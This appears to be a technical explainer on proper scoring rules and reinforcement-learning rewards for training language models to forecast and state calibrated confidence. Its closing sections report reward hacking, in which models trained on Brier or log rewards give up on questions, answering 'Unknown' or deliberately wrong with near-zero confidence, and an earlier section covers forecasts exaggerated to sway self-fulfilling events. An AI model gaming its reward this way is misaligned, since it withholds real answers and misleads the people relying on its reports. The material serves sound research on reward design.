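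Suppose a large group's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of their credits is exactly four times as large when the measured value is a surprising 1 or more as when it is the expected 0.5. Dividing the credits by their standard deviation therefore cuts the influence of the surprising value to a quarter, relative to the expected one, and the model learns as if surprises were rarer than they are.

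On yes-or-no questions, this kind of bias pushes forecasts to 0% or 100%. With numeric forecasts it should stop earlier, because once the answers are tightly clustered, nearly every measured value lies outside them, and the division treats all those values alike. Training with the fair CRPS and without the division would show how much of the overconfidence comes from the reward and how much from memorised examples.

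### Getting confidence from a second model

*From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the carbohydrates in a meal or the price of a product, without trying to obtain a distribution. It rewards each answer according to its error alone. PPO's second model, the critic, predicts this reward, so its prediction can serve as a measure of confidence in the answer.

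The forecaster's reward does not depend on its confidence, so it gains nothing by sounding confident or cautious. The critic's confidence score ranked answers by their errors better than token probabilities or the model's stated confidence did. The critic's score is a single number, so users can learn which estimates to distrust but don't get a range of likely values.

### Stated probabilities over eight bins

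The small-sample bias does not arise when the model writes out a whole distribution in one response. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations. Automated searches for faster kernels generate thousands of candidates, and timing each one on a GPU is slow. GPT-OSS-20B instead reads a candidate's code and forecasts its speed relative to a reference kernel, assigning probabilities to eight bins that range from at least four times slower to more than four times faster. If the model's confidence is reliable, a search can use the confident forecasts and time only the uncertain candidates on the GPU.

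They trained three copies of the model. The first received a reward of 1 if the bin it rated most likely was correct and 0 otherwise. The second received that reward plus (1 − Brier loss), and the third received it plus (1 − CRPS). Their Brier loss is half the sum of squared errors over the bins, and their CRPS is the ranked probability score from the section on numerical forecasts, divided by seven.

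In the table, ECE measures the gap between the probability the model gives its top-rated bin and how often the outcome falls in that bin. "Speed recovered" is the speed of the fastest kernel in a shortlist of the model's top-ranked candidates, as a percentage of the speed of the fastest kernel available, averaged over shortlists of 1% to 50% of the candidates.

| Reward | ECE | Speed recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
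| Untrained | 0.441 | 82.9% |
| Correctness | 0.410 | 81.6% |
| Correctness + CRPS | 0.416 | 81.8% |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.335 | 84.9% |

Adding the Brier term improved calibration clearly, while adding the CRPS made almost no difference. All three models remained poorly calibrated.

Khan and colleagues also checked whether errors shrink as stated confidence rises, which is necessary if people are to use only the most confident predictions. On their scale, 0 means errors never rise with confidence and 1 means they always do. The untrained model scored 0.22. Training on correctness alone worsened the score to 0.52, because the model became confident about some candidates it got badly wrong. Training with the Brier term gave a score of 0.05.

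### Does the correctness term spoil the reward?

This correctness reward does not encourage exaggeration, though adding one to a proper score could in principle do so. The correctness term depends only on which bin the model ranks first, and an honest forecast ranks the truly most likely bin first. An honest forecast therefore maximises the correctness term, and only an honest forecast maximises the Brier or CRPS term, so the sum is strictly proper.

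The reward would not be proper if the bonus were the probability the model gave to the correct bin, instead of a fixed 1 for ranking that bin first. That bonus is the linear score, which rewards exaggeration. With two bins and the same Brier term, a forecaster who believes 70% would do best to report 90%.

The CRPS term probably failed to improve calibration because it penalises overconfidence so lightly on this scale. Suppose the true chances of three neighbouring bins are 30%, 40% and 30%, and the model puts 100% on the middle one. Compared with forecasting the true chances, this lowers the expected reward by 0.27 under the Brier version and by 0.026 under the CRPS version. The correctness term switches between 0 and 1 by chance, and this noise can easily hide such a small penalty. Giving the CRPS term a larger weight might have helped, and would have kept the reward strictly proper.

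Each model trained for only 20 steps, with eight kernel comparisons per step. The untrained model's recovered speed varied by almost 4 percentage points between repeated evaluations, more than any change in that column. The Brier term improved ECE by much more than the variation between evaluations, although a second training run might give a different result.

Khan and colleagues then used the Brier-trained model in searches. The model ranked four times as many candidates as an ordinary search considers, and the search timed only the top quarter on the GPU. With the same number of GPU measurements as an ordinary search, this method found a faster kernel on three of six tasks, tied on one, and did 5% and 7% worse on the other two.

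### Training quantiles on pinball loss

Vedula and colleagues trained their price-forecasting model with supervised learning on pinball loss. They trained all of the language model Mistral-7B, along with the added layer that outputs the quantiles.

They compared this with two methods that leave the language model unchanged and use it only to turn descriptions into lists of numbers (embeddings). One trains a small network to predict quantiles from the embeddings, and the other uses the actual prices of similar products as its forecast. Calibration error here is the average gap between a quantile's level and the share of true prices below the predicted quantile. The last column is the width of the 95% interval divided by the true price.

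| Data | Method | Calibration error | CRPS skill (higher is better) | Relative width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon products | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.042 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Amazon products | Small quantile network | 0.045 | 0.03 | 16.76 |
| Amazon products | Prices of similar products | 0.010 | 0.42 | 6.12 |
| Used cars | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.054 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Used cars | Small quantile network | 0.020 | 0.01 | 13.41 |
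| Used cars | Prices of similar products | 0.022 | 0.62 | 2.64 |

Forecasts based on the prices of similar products were better calibrated than Mistral-7B's, but their intervals were about seven times as wide on the Amazon data and 13 times as wide on the car data. Neither forecast is ideal under the principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Mistral-7B has much higher CRPS skill because its sharper forecasts affect the score much more than its small calibration errors. The calibration error is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether Mistral-7B's intervals were too narrow or too wide.

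The small quantile network had almost no skill on either data set, and its intervals were very wide. Fine-tuning the whole language model extracted far more information from the descriptions, so the loss itself did not cause the wide intervals.

Training on the full distribution also improved the single best guess. For Amazon products, the quantile model's median price was off by 16.9% on average, compared with 20.8% for the same model trained with squared error to predict a single price.

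### Rewarding quantiles that the model writes

A model could also write its quantiles as text and be trained by reinforcement learning with the negative pinball loss as its reward. This reward is proper, and each rollout would contain a whole forecast. But GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards could again make the forecasts overconfident.

Suppose each rollout states a 5% and a 95% quantile, and both vary slightly and independently between rollouts. When the outcome falls inside the interval, lowering the upper end by one unit raises the reward by 0.05. When the outcome falls above the interval, raising the upper end by one unit raises the reward by 0.95. Without the division, these two effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the interval, which is the correct share for a 95% quantile.

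The division makes the typical difference between rollouts the same size in both cases. The pull on the upper end is then proportional to

- −0.71 if the outcome is inside the interval
- +1.00 if it is above
- −0.05 if it is below

By symmetry, the lower end behaves the same way. The pulls balance when about 30% of outcomes fall beyond each end, so the model's "90%" interval would contain only about 40%. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, avoids this.

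### Calibration can fail in the tails

Even supervised training on a proper score can leave forecasts of extreme events unreliable. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained models on the CRPS to forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They then examined winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5%. Forecasts are calibrated in this tail if they meet two conditions:

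- Winds above the threshold are as frequent as the forecasts say on average.
- When such a wind occurs, its strength is consistent with the part of the forecast distribution above the threshold.

Wessel and colleagues tried a simple statistical formula, a neural network that outputs the parameters of a distribution, and a more flexible network that generates samples. None of the three produced calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, so using a more flexible model did not solve the problem.

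A model that can't represent the true distribution has to fit some parts of it at the expense of others, and the CRPS penalizes errors in the tails only lightly. Wessel and colleagues note that training on the CRPS tends to produce narrower distributions than training on the log score does.

A miscalibrated forecast can even get a better proper score than a calibrated one. In a simulation, one forecast is calibrated overall but not in the upper tail, and another is calibrated in the upper tail but not overall. The blend of the two with the best log loss gives the first forecast a weight of 72%. This blend is calibrated neither overall nor in the upper tail, but its loss is 1.52, compared with 1.53 and 1.58 for the two forecasts alone.

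One remedy is to give thresholds above 12.5 metres per second extra weight in the CRPS integral, which keeps the score strictly proper. Another is to add a penalty for miscalibration in the tail. The penalty is zero for the true distribution, so it doesn't move the optimum if the model can represent that distribution, even though the penalty is not itself a proper score. On the wind data, the penalty made forecasts of extremes more reliable but worsened overall calibration and accuracy.

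The penalty has to cover both conditions for tail calibration. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in the strength of the extreme winds that occurred, and ignored how often the model predicted such winds, the forecasts improved on that check but became much worse on every other measure.

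## When does hedging still pay under a proper scoring rule?

A strictly proper rule gives the honest forecast the best expected score only if the recorded outcome is right, the forecaster aims only for the highest average score, and the forecast does not affect the event. A forecast nearer the middle can score higher than the honest one if some recorded outcomes are wrong, if a designer reshapes the reward, or if training penalises departures from a starting model whose forecasts are vague. A more extreme forecast usually does better if there is a prize for the top rank or if forecasts are self-fulfilling.

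### Mislabelled outcomes

A scoring rule compares the forecast with the recorded outcome, or label. Suppose errors flip a share e of the labels, whatever the true outcome. An event with chance q gets a "yes" label if it happens and the label is right, or if it doesn't happen and the label is wrong:

chance of a "yes" label = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = q(1 − 2e) + e

Under every strictly proper rule, this is the best report.

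| True chance | Best report, 1% of labels wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| 30% | 30.4% | 30.8% | 32.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 94.1% |

These error rates are realistic. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% for generated questions that an AI search service resolved, and notes that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or disputed resolutions.

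Label errors can make 3% the correct forecast of the label when the event itself has a 1% chance, so a model that reports 3% is hedging on the event. This shift is small in the middle of the scale, so label noise can't explain a model that answers 50% to everything. The shift is also hard to notice, because the hedged forecasts will look perfectly calibrated if the test labels contain errors at the same rate as the training labels.

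The penalty for ignoring label noise depends on the scoring rule. With 2% of labels wrong, reporting 1% for an event with a 1% chance adds 0.013 to the expected log loss but only 0.0004 to the expected Brier loss. Training on the log score therefore rewards hedging against bad labels much more strongly than training on the Brier score does.

One-sided resolution errors shift all the best forecasts in the same direction. Suppose a resolver misses 10% of the events that happened, because it finds no record of them, and never counts an event that didn't happen. A forecaster who believes an event has probability q then gets the best expected score by reporting 0.9q, so 90% becomes 81% and 10% becomes 9%.

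The choice of questions can push forecasts the other way. A question such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can only resolve early if the answer is yes. If a data set includes such questions only once they have resolved, a model trained on it will learn to overestimate how likely these events are. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier data set had resolved early.

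### Clamped forecasts and clipped rewards

Paleka and colleagues show that under label noise a forecaster can improve her log score by refusing to give extreme probabilities. In their example, the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a share e of the labels are wrong. A forecaster who reports the true chances has an average log loss of ½ + e. Another forecaster clamps her reports, raising any below t to t and lowering any above 1 − t to 1 − t. Her average loss is

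½ + e − t(1 + 2e) − ln(1 − t)

This is lowest at t = 2e/(1 + 2e). With 2% of labels wrong, she should report nothing below 3.8% or above 96.2%, which lowers her average loss by 0.0008. The gain is small because few events in the example have chances near 0% or 100%.

Clamping is also a crude correction. Reporting q(1 − 2e) + e on every question would lower the loss by 0.0014 and keep the order of the forecasts, whereas clamping gives 3.8% both to an event with a 0.1% chance and to one with a 3% chance.

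When labels are noisy, the log score is still strictly proper for the label, but the label is no longer quite what we want to forecast. Paleka and colleagues describe their result less precisely, as showing that label noise stops the log score from being strictly proper.

Unlike clamping, which changes the forecast that the reader sees, clipping during training changes only the number used to compute the reward. Turtel and colleagues, for example, clipped at 0.001 and 0.999 in their comparison of five rewards.

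This clipping therefore gives a model no reason to hedge, and it removes a reason to avoid writing 0%. If the limits were 5% and 95%, a model could write 0% for an event with a 4% chance without losing any reward. Turtel and colleagues' limits are too close to 0 and 1 for this to matter much. If even 1% of labels are wrong, the best report is never below 1%. The limits do cap the penalty from a single wrong label. A forecast of 0.001% followed by a wrong "yes" label gets a log reward of −6.9 with clipping and −11.5 without it.

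### Reshaped rewards

A designer might apply some function u to each question's score, for example to punish large misses more heavily. The forecaster's expected reward then becomes

q · u(S(p, 1)) + (1 − q) · u(S(p, 0))

Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, analyse this for all proper rules on yes-or-no questions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = q / (1 − q) × u′(S(p, 1)) / u′(S(p, 0))

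where u′ is the slope of u. For a report above 50%, the score is higher if the event happens. If u is concave, its slope is smaller at higher scores, so the last ratio is below 1 and the best report is less extreme than q. Below 50% the argument runs in reverse. A concave function therefore pulls reports towards 50%, and a convex one pushes them away. The table shows the best report for an event with an 80% chance.

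| Reward for each question | Shape of u | Best report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 − Brier loss | Straight | 80% |
| Square root of (1 − Brier loss) | Concave | 74% |
| Minus the square of the Brier loss | Concave | 61% |
| Square of (1 − Brier loss) | Convex | 100% |

A reward can also favor misreporting if the weight of a forecast depends on the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this fault in Good Judgment Open, a public site that averaged a forecaster's Brier loss over the time a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed and the early forecasts made up the whole score. Otherwise, they made up only a small part of it. In one of their examples, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and if it doesn't happen, the question stays open for a year and resolves no. A forecaster gets the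 best expected score by reporting 74% for the first two weeks.

### Risk-averse people

The same algebra describes a risk-averse person who is paid for her forecasts, where u is the value she places on each payment and is concave. Reinforcement learning maximises the average of whatever reward the designer supplies, so a language model in training isn't risk-averse unless someone builds risk aversion into the reward. The findings below concern people.

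According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that under the Brier score, risk-averse forecasters report nearly uniform probabilities and risk-seeking forecasters report very sharp probabilities. Armantier and Treich extend the result for risk aversion to every proper rule that gives a 50% report the same score whatever happens. Under these rules, more risk-averse forecasters report probabilities closer to 50%. In *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) find that risk aversion also pulls reported probabilities closer together when there are more than two outcomes.

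Armantier and Treich tested the theory on 301 people in Burkina Faso. They forecast the results of dice rolls, with true chances from 3% to 90%, for payments of up to 4,000 CFA francs (about 9 dollars) under a Brier rule. On average, participants overstated the low chances and understated the high ones, switching near 50%. Multiplying the payments by ten increased the bias. Their answers were less biased but noisier when the payments were hypothetical. The bias was also larger when the chances were harder to work out, which the standard theory of risk aversion doesn't predict.

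A risk-averse forecaster's reports change further when she has an outside stake in the event. If she will receive a bonus when the event happens, she lowers her report so that the score pays more when the bonus doesn't arrive. With a bonus of half the maximum payment, she reports honestly only when her belief is 25%. Participants who were due such a bonus did report lower probabilities. If the forecaster can also bet on the event at even odds, her best report is exactly 50% over a range of beliefs. Her belief determines the size of her bet, and she uses the forecast to even out her winnings, so the forecast reveals almost nothing about what she thinks.

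People with moderate beliefs often report exactly 50% even when they have no other stake in the outcome. Offerman and Palley (2016), in *Lossed in translation*, attribute this to loss aversion. Suppose a person measures gains and losses from the sure payment for a 50% report, and minds a loss twice as much as she enjoys an equal gain. Under the Brier score, if she raises her report slightly above 50%, she gains about as much if the event happens as she loses if it doesn't. Raising it is therefore worthwhile to her only if she thinks the event is more than twice as likely to happen as not. The same reasoning applies to lowering it, so she reports 50% for every belief between 33% and 67%.

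Researchers can correct for these attitudes by measuring them first. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues develop such a correction in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* and show in an experiment that it is feasible.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training set-ups subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one question, let π₀(p) be the probability that the starting model states the forecast p, π(p) the same probability for the trained model, and R(p) the expected reward for stating p. Training then maximises

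Σ π(p) · R(p) − β · Σ π(p) · ln(π(p) / π₀(p))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(p) to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

π(p) ∝ π₀(p) · exp(R(p) / β)

The best policy is therefore the starting model's own distribution, reweighted towards forecasts with higher rewards. If the starting model almost never writes 80%, the trained model will rarely write it unless β is small.

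Under the Brier reward, R(p) is −(p − q)² plus a constant. If the starting model's forecasts have roughly a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the trained model's forecasts do too, and their mean is

(βm + 2vq) / (β + 2v)

This is a weighted average of the old forecast and the correct one. The table shows where a model that starts at 50% ends up when the correct forecast is 80%.

| β | Starting forecasts vary by 10 points | Starting forecasts vary by 5 points |
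| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 79% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 51% |

"Vary" here refers to the standard deviation. A model that consistently says 50% is harder to shift than one whose answers are scattered. The same β would hold forecasts back less under the log reward, because that reward corrects errors in this range two to three times as strongly. Multiplying any reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

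In practice the penalty applies to the whole response, including the reasoning, but the formula for the stated forecast doesn't change because the reward depends only on that forecast.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model causes hedging only if that model is vague. If the starting model says 95% where the evidence supports 70%, the penalty preserves the overconfidence. Turtel and colleagues left the penalty out of their comparison of five rewards because it would have traded forecast quality against closeness to the starting model.

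### Why an unreliable estimate should move towards the base rate

A forecaster who often misreads evidence should give less extreme forecasts than her reading suggests. Suppose half of all questions have an 80% chance of yes and the other half a 20% chance. The evidence shows which kind a question is, but the forecaster misreads it a quarter of the time. Among the questions that look like 80% to her, three quarters really are and one quarter have a 20% chance. Events of this group therefore happen

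0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65% of the time

If she reports her reading of 80% or 20%, her expected Brier loss is 0.25, the same as if she answered 50% to every question. If she reports 65% or 35% instead, her expected loss falls to 0.2275.

This forecaster's 65% is the correct probability given what she can tell from the evidence, so it isn't hedged. The evidence supports a bolder forecast, but she can't read it reliably enough to make one. The stretching test from the first section distinguishes her from a forecaster who reads the evidence perfectly and reports 65% out of caution. Moving forecasts further from 50% would worsen her score but improve the cautious forecaster's.

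The general correction under the Brier score has a simple form. Let x be the raw estimate, b the base rate, A the variance across questions of the chances that the evidence supports, and N the variance of the forecaster's errors. If the errors average zero and are unrelated to those chances, the best straight-line correction is

b + A / (A + N) · (x − b)

Suppose the base rate is 30% and the chances supported by the evidence vary around it with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors in the raw estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a raw estimate of 80% should fall to 70%. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, it should fall to 55%. The estimate moves towards the base rate rather than 50%, so if only 10% of events happen, a raw estimate of 40% should also fall.

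A proper reward teaches this correction without anyone programming it, because the corrected forecasts score better against the outcomes.

Combining forecasts reverses part of the correction. If two people in the example misread evidence independently and both arrive at 65%, the chance that the question is of the 80% kind rises from 75% to 90%, and the right combined forecast is 74%. Averaging their reports would give 65%. This is one reason people who aggregate forecasts often push the average away from 50%, as the winning team in the US intelligence tournament did. Sempere and Lawsen caution that the tournament's scoring rule itself sometimes rewarded exaggeration, although they guess that the effect was small.

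### Contests that reward only the top rank

A forecaster who wants to finish first needs an unusually good score, even if trying for one lowers her average. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a coin flip that the forecasters can't see. Each of many events has a 2/3 chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a 1/3 chance if it lands tails, so the honest forecast for each event is 50%. The table gives the expected log reward per question, where higher is better.

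| Forecast for every event | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but almost never wins a long contest, because one of the other two nearly always beats her. An election can have the same effect as the coin. In a close race, a forecaster who assumes that one candidate will win, and bases all her other forecasts on that, has about an even chance of a very good score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They say it remains unclear whether language models use such strategies.

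This works even when the events are not linked. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with five numerical questions, 30 ordinary forecasters and one who knew the true distributions. That forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported honestly, and 17.3% of the time when she misstated the standard deviation on two of the questions. In a second simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, skilled forecasters who changed their forecast closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random were the most likely to reach the top five. Honest skilled forecasters were the least likely of the four groups to do so, behind even the unskilled.

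The incentive to distort any one forecast weakens as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores. Unlike ordinary training on average scores, picking the best of many trained models on one small test set is a contest for the top score, and it can favour an overconfident model that got lucky.

### Forecasts that affect the outcome

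McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring rules assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Published forecasts can break this assumption. Forecasting a high probability of a bank run may frighten depositors into starting one, and a flood warning may lead people to strengthen the defences.

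In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it is still correct after it has influenced the event. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. A misreport of size d adds only d² to the Brier loss, but it can change how predictable the event is by an amount proportional to d, which is the larger effect when d is small enough.

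In their simplest model, the fixed point is p*, and raising the forecast by one point changes the event's chance by α points. Minimising the expected Brier loss when α is below ½ gives

p − ½ = (p* − ½) · (1 − α) / (1 − 2α)

with p limited to the range from 0 to 1. The table uses a fixed point of 80%. The first row extends the formula to a forecast that makes the event less likely, which their simulations don't cover.

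| Effect of the forecast (α) | Best report | Actual chance after that report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 (self-defeating) | 76% | 81% |
| 0 (none) | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 80% |
| 0.2 (self-fulfilling) | 90% | 82% |

A forecaster whose forecasts affect the event gains by making the event more certain. She does this by exaggerating when forecasts are self-fulfilling, and by hedging when they are self-defeating, since a lower forecast then makes the event more likely.

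Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

Honest forecasts can also differ in score. In one example of a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 at 10% and 90% but 0.24 at 60%, so a forecaster choosing among the three has a reason to avoid 60%, even if that brings about the bank run.

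For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some proper rules keep the best report arbitrarily close to the resulting probability if the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because they must penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule achieves this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate the event in a model where audits are possible.

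The training runs described in earlier sections mostly avoid the problem because they use events that have already resolved, which the model's forecasts can't change. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast lead to fixed points. The incentive would return if a developer rewarded a model for live forecasts that people acted on before the event.

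## Can a model gain by giving vague or wrong answers with low confidence?

In the forecasts discussed so far, the model chose only the probability of a given event. With an open-ended question, such as "Who will be the next head of the central bank?", it also chooses the answer. If the reward is only the Brier score of the stated confidence, the model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Models trained this way have learned to do so. Adding a reward for correct answers removes this incentive under the Brier score but not under the log score.

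### How a wrong answer can earn the best score

Suppose a model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right. If the model is rewarded by the Brier score alone and honestly states 40% confidence, its expected reward is −q(1 − q) = −0.24, where q is the chance that the answer is right. If it instead answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence, it gets the highest possible reward, 0, because that answer is wrong and 0% is exactly its chance of being right.

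The Brier score is still proper, because reporting honest confidence gives the best expected score for any given answer. But propriety only applies to reports about a single event, and here the model also chooses the event by choosing its answer.

The usual repair adds 1 to the reward for a correct answer. The best expected reward is then

q − q(1 − q) = q²

The best expected reward is q², where q is the probability that the answer is correct. It rises with q, so the model does best to give its most likely answer. But this depends on the size of the penalty. If a designer doubles the Brier term, the best expected reward becomes 2q² − q, which is negative whenever q is below one half. Answering "Unknown" with zero confidence still earns 0, so in those cases it earns more on average than the model's best guess with honest confidence.

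The table gives the expected reward for an honest report.

| Chance that the answer is right | Brier alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

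With the log score, a deliberately wrong answer beats any honest guess whose chance is below about 65%.

The extra 1 also follows from the Brier score for several outcomes, which sums the squared errors over all of them. Suppose the model gives its named answer probability p and every other answer zero. If the named answer is right, the loss is (1 − p)². If it is wrong, the loss is p² for the named answer plus 1 for the true answer. One minus this loss equals the correctness reward plus the Brier reward. "Unknown" no longer gets a perfect score because the true answer has zero probability, which adds 1 to the loss.

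### A combined reward that works

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call training on this sum RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They also prove which other scoring rules would work. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) the losses for stating confidence p in a right and a wrong answer. The likeliest answer is always the best choice if and only if

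S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

The left side is the extra loss from being right instead of wrong after stating confidence p. If it exceeds the bonus λ, a model that states low confidence scores better when its answer is wrong. For the Brier score, the extra loss is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is the smallest bonus that always prevents this. For the log score, the extra loss is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus always prevents it.

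Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs mixed in with several distracting ones. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They trained it using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation.

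The table compares RLCR with two alternatives. One trains the model on correctness alone, and the other adds a second language model trained to judge that model's answers. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The last two columns are averages over six other data sets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier loss | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
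| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but its stated confidence was only moderately informative. A model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would have a Brier loss of 0.235, not much worse than RLCR's 0.21.

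The reward affected calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

They also sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%, but on unfamiliar data sets they were often higher, so the model's remaining fault there was overconfidence rather than hedging.

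Later experiments found a larger drop in accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics tests. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a version of Llama-8B. The theorem describes the best possible policy, which a training run may not reach.

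### Models that gave up on hard questions

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested what happens when the reward favours wrong answers, and called the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on two mathematics data sets and two versions of HotpotQA, again without GRPO's division. The table shows the share of correct answers.

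| Reward | BigMath, hard | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, medium | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness + Brier | 31.2% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | 27.5% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
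| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When trained with the Brier score or the log score as the only reward, the model answered almost no questions correctly on any data set. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Relative to training on correctness alone, doubling the Brier term cut accuracy on HotpotQA-Modified by 16% on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts larger losses on harder questions, because an honest guess earns less reward than a wrong answer given with low confidence only when the guess's chance of being right is below a break-even point. That point is 50% for the doubled Brier term and 65% for the log version, which reduced accuracy more.

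But the theory doesn't explain why the doubled Brier term barely changed the results on BigMath, even though the model got only about a third of the hard problems right. Tan and colleagues leave open when the behaviour appears. It may depend on whether the model can tell in advance which questions it will fail. On HotpotQA-Modified, a missing paragraph is a visible clue. If the model can't tell, it has to give up on everything or nothing, and which earns more reward depends on its overall success rate. On DeepMath, training on correctness alone gave accuracies of 53%, 39% and 42% at the three levels of difficulty, so giving up on everything probably earned more reward, and the model did so. On the original HotpotQA, the same training gave 66%, slightly above both break-even points, and neither faulty reward lowered accuracy by more than about a percentage point.

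Giving the log term less weight nearly removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. When Tan and colleagues multiplied it by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. A deliberately wrong answer then earns a higher expected reward only if the best guess has less than about a 1.3% chance of being correct. Clipping the stated confidence near 0 and 1 would remove the incentive in those cases too.

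### Too little reward for a long shot

A reward can favour the most likely answer but give the model little incentive to find it. Because q² is nearly flat near zero, finding an answer with a 10% chance of being correct instead of one with no chance adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 if the reward depended only on correctness. In forecasting, even a good answer to an open-ended question may have only a 10% chance of being correct, so noise could easily hide such a small gain.

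*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained to forecast events by giving an answer and a confidence level. Training on the Brier score alone improved accuracy, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for correctness cut this share to about 4%. Accuracy rose further, and the Brier score on validation questions was equally good.

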